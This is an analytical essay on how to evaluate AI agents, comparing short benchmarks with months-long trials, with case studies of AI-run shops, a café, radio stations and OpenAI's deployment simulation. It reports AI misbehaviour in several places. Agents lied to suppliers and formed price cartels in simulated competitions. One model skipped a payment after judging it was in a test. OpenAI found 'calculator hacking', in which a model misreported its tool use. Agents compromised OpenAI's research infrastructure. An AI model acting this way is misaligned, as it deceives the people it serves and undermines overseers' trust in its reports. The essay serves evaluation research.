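These problems all come from the choice of tasks and the grading. A company can give an agent fifty of the company's past jobs, mix the results with work by its staff, and have an experienced person grade them without knowing which is which. This takes days of a skilled person's time but does not require running the agent for months.

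### How far better short tests can go

These results could support an argument against long trials. Repeated runs measure consistency, paraphrases show whether wording matters, and skilled reviewers find work that only looks finished. Short tests are also much better than long trials for studying faults in tools. If the ledger software fails on one call in 1,000, a trial would need about 20,000 calls to include 20 failures. A tester who injects faults with a probability of 0.2, as Rabanser and colleagues did, would see 20 in about 100 calls. Most models in their study already coped well with such faults, so a long trial would probably find few further problems of that kind.

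Testers can also make the injected faults more realistic. If calls fail independently one time in five, an agent that tries three times will fail all three less than once in 100. Simple retries would not get it through an hour-long ledger outage that starts after half a batch of invoices has been entered. But a tester who has thought of this outage can stage it within a morning.

Rabanser and colleagues also recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of each task, with renamed fields, reordered data or different faults, so that agents cannot look up the answers to a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI notes that flaws in evaluations are becoming easier to detect as models improve. Short tests will probably keep getting better, and some of what a trial would find today may soon be easier to find in other ways.

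The sceptic is right about nearly everything these studies measured. A company that has never run its agent on the same invoice five times should not start with a three-month trial. The trial would produce errors, many of them avoidable, and someone would have to clean up after each one. The case for a trial has to rest on what good short tests do not measure.

### What only extended use exposes

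Some failures are hard to reproduce in a test that starts afresh each time. They come from memory and files that build up, surroundings that change, users who adapt, software updates, and combinations that nobody thought to test. Some of these causes need more real time than others to produce failures, and a short test can partly cover some of them.

Short benchmarks can miss errors caused by an agent's memory. The invoice agent might keep notes about suppliers, and after one unusual invoice it might wrongly note that a paper merchant's prices include tax. It would then enter that merchant's next forty invoices incorrectly. If it later checked the note against the ledger, it would find forty entries consistent with the note. In a benchmark, the tester would have deleted the note along with the workspace before it could cause these errors.

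Some evidence suggests that notes can do harm. When Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a scratchpad, none of the ten models did better on the long tasks and some did worse, perhaps because writing notes used up steps. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on tasks that they made progressively longer. As the tasks grew, a larger share of the failures involved poor planning or memory, such as forgetting a restriction in the original instructions. Single tasks like these give only indirect evidence about an agent that keeps its notes for weeks.

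A tester could not easily fake such a workspace by hand, because its contents depend on the agent's own mistakes. But those mistakes depend more on a long sequence of work than on a long period of time, so the tester could feed the agent three months of old invoices over a weekend without wiping anything in between. That would cover much of the problem at a fraction of the cost of a live trial, but it would leave out supplier complaints about wrong payments and a clerk's correction of the note.

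The systems around an agent also change while it is working. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that kept querying a database using its old layout after someone had renamed columns and added tables. Because the agent hadn't checked for changes, some queries failed and others could return wrong results without any error. A tester can rename a column in a few minutes, but it is harder to predict which of a company's systems will change in the next three months and whether the agent's notes will be out of date.

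*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that legal staff at a large aerospace company had built themselves and were using for sensitive work. When someone asked how they would find out if it stopped working properly, nobody knew. For example, if an agent's access to a folder expires, it may keep answering from the documents it can still open. An extended trial could show whether anyone in the department notices, which depends on the people and their routines as much as on the agent.

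People change their behaviour as well. A clerk who finds no mistakes for three weeks will probably check less carefully in the fourth. Suppose the agent gets two invoices in 100 wrong and the clerk at first catches nine mistakes out of ten. One wrong payment then gets through for every 500 invoices. If the clerk later catches only half the mistakes, one gets through for every 100 invoices, five times as many, even though the agent has not changed. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its output before it takes effect. A company that relies on review therefore has to know how good the review is after two months, which is hard to learn from a simulated user with no memory of last week.

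Staff may also adapt in ways that help the agent, such as writing clearer requests or keeping certain suppliers away from it. A one-day test would then make the agent look worse than it would be in practice. METR raises the possibility that maintainers' standards for code may shift as agents write and review more of it. If the standards of the people judging the agent shift during a trial, the company would need to keep some fixed examples to check their judgments against.

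Software updates are the weakest reason for a long trial, because a company can repeat the short tests after every known change and at regular intervals in case there are others. A provider may replace the model or change how a tool returns its results, and the agent may then behave differently although the company has changed nothing. Princeton University's summary of the reliability research recommends regular re-testing, and Levy and Berger propose scheduled checks that the agent can reach its sources, that its tools return the expected fields, and that somebody is still responsible for it. They tried their prototype on only six scenarios, which they wrote themselves, so nobody knows how many real failures such checks would catch. The checks could still miss problems caused by an update, for example if a new model misreads abbreviations in notes written by the previous one.

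The final reason is the closest to test flying because it concerns conditions the tester has not listed. If someone can name 20 conditions that might matter, such as a duplicate invoice, a foreign currency or an absent manager, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Software can generate many of these combinations, but none that involve a condition nobody wrote down.

Khanal and colleagues met such a problem in a trial run of their own benchmark. Three models reached their provider's daily limit on free requests after finishing the short tasks but before starting the long ones. The missing long tasks raised the models' apparent success rates by up to 15 per cent. Nobody had set out to test request limits, but the run exposed the problem because it was long and used the same service that an ordinary customer would. A brief check of each model would not have reached the limit.

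As with test flying, a realistic trial works only for combinations of conditions that are fairly common. A trial of 3,000 invoices will probably include a combination that arises once in every 1,000, but has only about a 3 per cent chance of including one that arises once in every 100,000. To guard against a very large payment to the wrong account, the tester would do better to think of ways it could happen and try to cause each one.

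## What long trials of AI agents in real work have found

Several organisations have put AI agents in charge of real work for weeks or months. These were experiments that the agents did not have to pass, but they are the closest existing counterparts to an extended trial. They show which failures appear only in long use and which a tester could have found in an afternoon.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent was told to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set prices, searched the web, kept notes and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

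Part of this trade was staged. The agent's emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesalers without telling the agent. The customers were real, but they were Anthropic employees who tried from the start to make the agent misbehave.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, bought a lot of them and sold them at a loss. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

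A short test would have shown most of these failures. In a single conversation, a tester can ask for a discount or offer far too much for a drink, then repeat the request fifty times. But a test that ended too soon would have recorded one of the discount failures as a success. A customer pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

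A long run also produced the strangest failure. On 31 March the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person, and the next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It also tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff before it returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused this, so nobody can say whether a longer history, a particular message or chance would make it happen again.

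### The same shop with newer models

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes how the business improved and weeks with a loss became rare. Claude Sonnet 4.0 ran the shop at first, and Sonnet 4.5 later took over. The agent now had a database of customers and orders, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. Anthropic added a second agent as manager and a third to design custom merchandise, and opened machines in New York and London.

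The newer models probably helped, but the trial cannot show how much, because Anthropic also changed the tools, the instructions and the number of agents, and kept changing them throughout. Anthropic thought one of the most effective changes was making the agent research the price and delivery time before it answered a customer. That change might have helped the older model too.

Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after the manager agent arrived, but that measure alone is misleading. The manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money despite the manager.

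The customers had changed too. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which made the later months easier for the agent. The company then took the shop to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters were new to it. According to Futurism, the agent started there with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was soon ruined. Months of trading with the same people had shown little about how the agent would cope with new ones, much as Eclipse would have learned little about Florida from more flight hours over New Mexico.

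Real customers raised situations that a tester would not have thought of. One engineer asked the shop to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. That conversation is easy to turn into a five-minute test, but hardly anyone would have written the test beforehand. When someone reported shoplifting, the shop agent tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

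Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human support. Some of this was stacking shelves, but some was getting the agents out of trouble with customers. Because Anthropic doesn't report how often that happened, the profit figures can only be read as the combined results of the agents and the people helping them.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has since made much larger claims. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says that the machine did so well after six months that it became a bit boring, and that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. The article also describes a trial in which an agent had to buy supplies for a conference while about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break it. The agent refused to buy firearms and was not fooled by a forged letter from the hotel. But when it received dozens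 of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event. A tester could probably have found this problem within an hour by sending the agent a hundred requests at once.

### What the real shop added to the simulated one

Andon Labs had already built a simulated version of the job, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its vending machine and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. A formula calculates sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products, and an AI model writes the suppliers' emails. A run can last 2,000 messages, which takes 5 to 10 hours of real time, and each model gets five runs.

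Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. The model's worst run ended at $476 with no sales. In its shortest run, the agent treated orders as delivered before they had arrived and failed to stock the machine. It then declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee that the simulation was still charging. Every model had runs that went wrong like this, and the failures did not cluster around the point where the agent's working memory filled up.

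Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. This spread makes Project Vend harder to interpret, because Anthropic ran its month in the office only once. If the agent there was about as erratic, luck could have largely determined whether the month ended in profit or loss.

The simulation showed that an agent could lose control of a simple business over a long run. It could not show an agent giving the stock away, because its customers were a formula and could not ask for discounts, lie or propose onion contracts. The real shop's main addition was customers who could talk to the agent.

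Andon Labs then used some of what it learned from the real trial to improve the next version of its cheaper, simulated test, which other models could then take. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation now covers a full year and includes suppliers who try to cheat, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

Newer models do not always do better on Vending-Bench. In a mid-2026 talk, Petersson (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had both earned less than the older Opus 4.7. He linked Opus 4.8's lower earnings to Anthropic removing some training meant to teach business skills. A company that had tested Opus 4.7 for three months and then upgraded would have had a model that was worse at running a shop and a trial report that no longer applied.

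The simulated results also seem to conflict with Petersson's claim about humans. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, and Epoch AI notes that the top models make only a small fraction of that. Skill may matter less in running a small office machine than in the simulation.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *AutoVend*. They built a simulation from six months of sales records covering 99 real vending machines, and had one agent manage 20 machines for 180 simulated days, paying for every restocking visit. They tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and four of them did worse than a rule-based stock-control program. On records held back for checking, the simulation came within 0.7 per cent of total sales, but its errors for single machines in single weeks added up to 47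 per cent of sales, and nobody has checked whether its customers respond to prices as real ones do. Still, the study compared its agents with a rule-based program. Project Vend did not, so nobody knows whether simple rules would have run Anthropic's refrigerator at a larger profit.

One weakness of simulated businesses is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. In one run that Petersson described, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Agents have also lied to suppliers and formed price cartels. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a competition in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. It is hard to tell from such runs how the same models would treat real people.

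### A café, a store and four radio stations

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents harder jobs. In mid-April it opened a café in Stockholm with an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the Associated Press (2026), the agent oversaw almost everything except making and serving the coffee. It had a budget of about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

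It then bought far too much, including 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that it also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The staff displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

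Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the cause was the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, the agent had no record of buying the goods. If she is right, a benchmark that starts each task afresh would miss the fault, but a simulated month of ordering would probably show it, since models in the first Vending-Bench had also forgotten orders. By contrast, a tester could have caught the mistake with the eggs on the first day by asking for a shopping list and comparing it with the kitchen.

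Gemini spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000. When a customer claimed to have a 99 per cent discount, it explained how to get a barista to apply it. Around the beginning of June, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, and the losses stopped growing. GPT-5.5 was harder to fool, but it made a subtler mistake. When the team asked it to justify the café's opening hours, it concluded that they were the best ones because there had never been any sales outside them.

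Lukas Petersson warned that the change was not a fair comparison, because Gemini, unlike GPT-5.5, had run the café during the publicity of its opening. The improvement also did not make the café a success. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A human manager might also have failed at the same location, so without a comparable café run by a human, the losses are weak evidence about the agent.

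Andon Labs' San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened in April with a Claude agent as its manager. By 22 June the store had made 512 sales worth $17,194 and used $15,744 of model time. The agent hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay. In August it decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had to be reminded of the lateness policy it had written. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

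This is a good example of what a long trial can find. The agent wrote a rule, weeks of other work followed, and a real employee's behaviour gradually made the rule relevant. A tester could stage something similar by planting a rule in the agent's notes, but would first have to suspect that the agent might lose track of its own rules. Without the reminder, the agent might have let the lateness continue, and a log that recorded only the dismissal, not the reminder, would have missed the failure.

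Andon Labs also ran four radio stations, each with a different developer's model. In June the Gemini station played a listener's request for "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, and apologised after other listeners complained. A single incident gives almost no idea of how often such a failure would happen, so the team copied the station's real history into a simulation and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

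Even 25 refusals in 25 attempts leave some doubt, because a model that would play the song 11 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of refusing 25 times in a row. But it seems sensible to use the radio station to find cases and short repeated tests to measure them. Here a listener supplied a case that the testers had not listed, and a repeated test then measured it for four models at once, which the station could not have done.

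### The AI Village

Unlike the agents in the shops and the café, those in the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, pursue open goals, such as raising money for charity or building an audience for a newsletter. The agents come from several developers and share a group chat. According to AI Village, they can do what a person with a computer can do, including sending emails, making websites and posting on social media.

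According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the agents made $200 by selling their own merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. The organisers had already closed the chat to the public, so the agents had little direct help. But many of their customers and readers already followed the project, an audience that an unknown business would not have at the start.

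Counting in calendar days also overstates how much work the agents did. From late October 2025 they ran for four hours a day, so the 11 days that AI Digest reported they had spent trying to build a popular puzzle game amounted to 44 hours of running time. They spent most of that time on problems with publishing the game and logging in, and they also sent more than 120 marketing emails.

Later models avoided some of the early failures. OpenAI's o3 regularly dropped its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, and it made up resources such as a phone or a budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent days insisting it was trapped and then published a plea for help. AI Digest had not seen GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro do these things, and it found that Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Claude Sonnet 3.7. But the comparison is uneven, because GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had been in the Village for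 less than two months when AI Digest published its review in February.

An invented budget could easily turn up in a one-hour test. Seeing a model give up after days of setbacks takes a longer test, although a tester could speed this up by making every tool fail. More capable models did not guarantee better results. In May 2026 AI Village published a post called *More capable AI, less money raised*, with the subtitle "It helps if your donors are human", which suggests the audience mattered more than the agents' ability.

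### Routine use inside AI companies

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents finished research tasks that its staff needed done. Of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users.

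The average therefore depends heavily on the operational profile, meaning the kinds of work a system does in use and the share of each. If a team's work were four-fifths monitoring and one-fifth serving code, those two rates would give an overall success rate of about 68 per cent. With the shares reversed, the same agent would succeed about 36 per cent of the time. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. They may have kept back tasks they expected the agents to fail, or handed over harder ones as the agents improved, so the rise from 23 to 46 per cent could overstate or understate the progress.

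OpenAI recorded human help, which Anthropic did not count in Project Vend. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The share of such tasks that agents finished alone was therefore less than half of the headline success rate. The success rate also does not show whether the work produced more science. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but they also had much more computing power by then.

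A success rate can also leave out the failure that matters most. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training, and some training of its latest models stopped for two weeks. An agent could finish 95 per cent of its tasks and still cause one such incident, so a trial report would have to list these incidents separately.

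Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

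Like the invoice clerk who stops checking after three good weeks, users seem to give up routine approval as they gain experience, but they may replace it with a different kind of monitoring. The figures do not include how many mistakes new or experienced users caught. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent, so the experienced users who remained may be the more trusting ones.

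### Comparison with test flying

None of these trials would satisfy an aviation authority, and they were not meant to. The differences still affect what their results can support.

| Trial | Was the system fixed? | Was the work representative? | What did the published record include? | Did anyone independent take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | No, the models, tools and instructions changed | Real sales, but mostly to Anthropic staff | Profits and selected failures | Reporters, at one site |
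| Andon Café | No, the model changed after launch | A real café with unusual publicity | Sales, losses and selected failures | Labour inspectors, who checked the workplace |
| Andon Market | No, it used three Claude models by June | A real store with few customers | Sales, costs and selected failures | No independent evaluator |
| AI Village | No, models joined and left | Goals chosen by the organisers | Achievements and selected failures | AI Digest, which did not develop the models |
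| OpenAI's research agents | No, newer models arrived | Yes, for research at OpenAI | Success rates and some data on human help | No independent evaluator |

Changing the system was reasonable while the aim was to learn. Anthropic would have learned little from six months with an unchanged agent that kept giving away tungsten cubes. Aircraft manufacturers also change designs during testing, but they may then have to fly more hours. In these trials nobody checked how much of the earlier experience still applied after each change, so the final figures do not describe any single version.

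Most of the successes are demonstrations. The café agent found staff and obtained a permit, but estimating how reliably it would do so again requires a count of its attempts as well as its successes. Estimating failure rates also requires a count of attempts, and the trials included fewer opportunities for faults to appear than their length in months suggests. If a fault affected one sale in 500, there was about a 64 per cent chance that it would appear at least once in Andon Market's 512 sales. For a fault that affected one sale in 5,000, the chance was about 10 per cent.

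OpenAI's figures are the closest to evidence of reliability, because they come from ordinary work and separate the kinds of task, but the company is reporting on its own product. Andon Labs does not develop the models it tests, but Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that its main business is safety testing for the companies that do. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing. That seems too harsh, since Andon Labs has published many failures that reflect badly on its agents and the models behind them. However, odd failures make better stories than dull ones, so the public knows about the eggs and the rubber gloves but cannot tell whether the café ever paid a supplier twice.

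## Choosing the work, the users and the setting of an agent trial

A designer who wants to measure failure rates rather than collect anecdotes has to choose the tasks first. If the mix of tasks is wrong, the trial may measure failure rates precisely, but they will not be the rates for any real job. The designer then has to decide where the agent will work, who will interact with it and how much damage it could do there. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

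### Building the operational profile

The best source for an operational profile is a record of work that people have already done. For an agent that will help in an accounts office, the designer could take three months of emails, ledger entries and payment requests, draw a few hundred at random and sort them into kinds. A shorter period, such as a single week, might miss the month-end rush. Some phone calls and favours leave no record, so it also helps to sit with the staff for a few days. The sample should cover all the work the agent is meant to do, including jobs that staff would rather keep back because they expect the agent to fail.

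If the trial copies these shares, it will measure everyday work well and rare work badly. In the invented example below, the designer allots 1,000 tasks and gives rare and risky work more than its share.

| Kind of task | Share of real work | Tasks in the trial | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering supplier invoices | 60% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Answering suppliers' emails | 22% | 200 | 12 | 6% |
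| Matching payments to bank statements | 12% | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Chasing missing approvals | 5% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | 1% | 100 | 12 | 12% |

The agent failed 48 times in 1,000 tasks, or 4.8 per cent. The office should expect a lower rate, because the trial contained ten times the usual share of bank-detail changes. To correct for this, the designer multiplies each failure rate f by that task's share s of real work and adds up the results:

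F = Σ sᵢfᵢ = (0.60 × 2) + (0.22 × 6) + (0.12 × 5) + (0.05 × 10) + (0.01 × 12) ≈ 3.7 per cent

Bank-detail changes make up only about 3 per cent of the failures in that corrected figure, but they are the most worrying because a common fraud is to write to the office posing as a supplier and ask it to pay into a new account. A trial with the same mix of tasks as real work would have included only ten such changes, and an agent that gets 12 per cent of them wrong has a 28 per cent chance of getting all ten right. The designer should therefore test more of them and set a separate failure limit for them.

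A live trial of 1,000 tasks would include only about ten real requests to change bank details. To reach 100, the designer would have to take the other 90 from old files or stage them.

The profile should describe people as well as tasks. Some suppliers write in half-sentences, some managers take three days to approve anything, and occasionally someone pushes hard for an early payment. Volunteers who like the agent don't represent these people well. Neither do users who have had months to get used to it, as Project Vend's move to a newsroom showed.

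Ordinary work also includes faults in the agent's tools, documents and access. To reproduce these, the designer might withdraw the purchase-order search for a morning, attach last year's price list to a request, or let the agent's access to a folder lapse. Short tests can measure how often an agent copes with such faults, so the trial needs only a few, to find out whether the agent tells anyone and whether the staff notice. The designer should count these cases separately, because otherwise the failure rate will depend on how many faults the designer planted.

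### Agents without a single profile

An airliner has nearly one operational profile, in which it takes off, climbs, cruises and lands within operating limits that are part of its type certificate. Test flights can still miss part of that profile, as Eclipse's did when they took place mostly in dry air. A general-purpose agent might enter invoices at one company, rewrite software at another and draft contracts at a third, and its average performance across all three would not describe how well it does at any one of them.

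An agent's failure rate can differ even between two accounts offices. In an office where supplier emails made up 60 per cent of the work and invoices only 20 per cent, with the other shares much as in the table, the same agent would fail about 5.4 per cent of the time instead of 3.7 per cent.

One answer is to approve an agent only for stated uses. An approval might cover entering invoices and answering suppliers, with a named set of tools and no power to send payments. An aircraft's operating limitations work in a similar way, but limits on an agent are harder to enforce. An agent without access to the payroll system cannot run the payroll, but a clerk can still ask it whether a contract is legal.

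Alternatively, each organisation could run its own trial before it relies on the agent, much as airlines fly proving flights. Such a trial covers the actual ledger, suppliers and clerks that the agent will deal with. But small companies may not be able to run one, and separate trials would find many of the same faults over and over. It seems sensible to run one large trial to look for faults that most users share, and then have each organisation run a short trial on its own profile.

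### Four possible settings

The designer can run the same profile in a simulation, in shadow running, in live use inside the developer's own company, or in live use with outside organisations. Trials closer to real use generally give better evidence, but mistakes in them do more harm.

| Setting | What it leaves out | Who could be harmed | Consent and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Real reactions, and anything the designer did not build | Nobody, if it is sealed off from the outside world | No problem with invented data, but real records need permission |
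| Shadow running | The effects of the agent's own actions | Nobody directly, though private data could leak | The agent reads messages from people who may not know about it |
| Live use inside the developer | Users who know little about AI | Staff, and outsiders who deal with them | Staff can agree, but may find it hard to refuse |
| Live use with outside organisations | Very little | Customers, suppliers and the public | An organisation can agree for itself but not for everyone who writes to it |

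In shadow running, the agent receives each real invoice as it arrives and proposes what to do. The software records the proposal but does not carry it out, and a clerk does the work as usual. Somebody later compares the proposal with what the clerk did.

The clerk will not always be right. If the clerk gets 2 per cent of invoices wrong and the agent gets 3 per cent wrong, independently of each other, they will disagree on almost 5 per cent, and the agent will be right in about two-fifths of those cases. An experienced person therefore has to judge each disagreement, preferably without knowing which answer came from the clerk.

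A bigger weakness of shadow running is that the ledger contains only the clerk's entries. When the agent proposes the wrong tax on Monday, the clerk enters the right amount, so the agent starts Tuesday from a correct ledger and its errors have little chance to build up. Nobody relies on the agent either, so the trial cannot show whether people's checking gets worse over time. If the agent needs to ask a supplier a question, it never gets an answer. A few weeks of shadow running are still a good way to decide whether the agent should have any live permissions.

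### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A simulation is only useful if it predicts what happens in real use, and OpenAI has checked the predictions of one kind, deployment simulation, against what actually happened. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They pick a user's message at random from past conversations with the current model, delete everything after it and have the new model write the next reply.

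An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. An AI grader with fixed instructions counts the known kinds, and the share of replies showing each kind becomes its forecast. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

One study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series, and tracked 20 faults, such as lying about tool results or producing banned sexual content. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the analysis. The study excluded business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so the sample probably contains little of the work an office agent would do.

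OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of fault rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much worse. One was for "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.4 uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

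Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation predicts if a fault will become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of past messages that had led models to misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in 7.

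The gap is less impressive than it looks. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremist content, where no model failed that test, so it predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less, the simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times.

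The simple assumption that the new model will fail as often as the old one is also hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption on 11 of the 20 faults, but no better overall on the team's main statistical measure. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Those are the faults a developer most needs to know about, but the developer cannot tell beforehand which ones they will be.

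The team fixed the final GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real figures, but after the model's release and some improvements to the method. That is still a much stronger check than most tests of AI models get, since few developers publish a predicted failure rate and then check it against the real one.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay software. Williams and colleagues showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The fault rates should have matched the real ones, but some were far off. The researchers estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with perfect replay software. An accounts office could run the same check by replaying last month's work with the agent that did it. If the failure rates differ a lot, the simulation needs repair before anyone uses it to judge a new agent.

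In the one case available, the audit for unlisted faults would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before the model's release. But the team ran that audit in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is much harder for agents because an agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and the files and websites it used have often changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

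Williams and colleagues therefore used a second AI model to simulate the tools. They worked from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the simulated replies realistic, they gave the second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. If the agent repeated a call from the original record, the second model could return the original result, even if it was an error.

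To check the realism, they showed another model one real ending and one simulated ending of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judging model picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator had all the extra help, that rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. But all the forecasting results above come from chat, so realistic tools make accurate forecasts for agents more likely without proving that the forecasts are accurate.

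### Replay with public data

Outside testers cannot see OpenAI's private records, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Its users had free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed that researchers could publish their anonymised chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given fault 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

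An outsider can therefore get a rough idea of a chat model's faults, although OpenAI warns that people now use AI differently and old conversations may miss current failures. Nobody has shown that this method works for agents. A company that wants to test an office agent is better placed than most outsiders because it has its own records.

### What replay cannot show

Deployment simulation has the new model add one reply to an old situation, so the model never has to deal with the results of that reply. If the office replays an invoice from the sixth week of last quarter, the new agent starts with the ledger and notes that the old agent left. By the sixth week of its own service, the new agent would have made different mistakes and written different notes, which a long trial is supposed to reveal.

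In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. This may well hold for the faults they tracked in chat, most of which appear within a single reply. But it is weak evidence about agents whose errors surface later, such as a wrong note that does no visible harm until a supplier complains a month afterward.

The people in the records were also reacting to the old model. Users may give a better model harder work, or stop checking what it does. Replaying the records can't show this, because they don't contain the messages users would write to the new model.

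Rare faults are a problem here too. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

Old records also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week within one release than between successive releases. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but the finding still suggests that designers should draw their operational profile from recent work and update it during a long trial.

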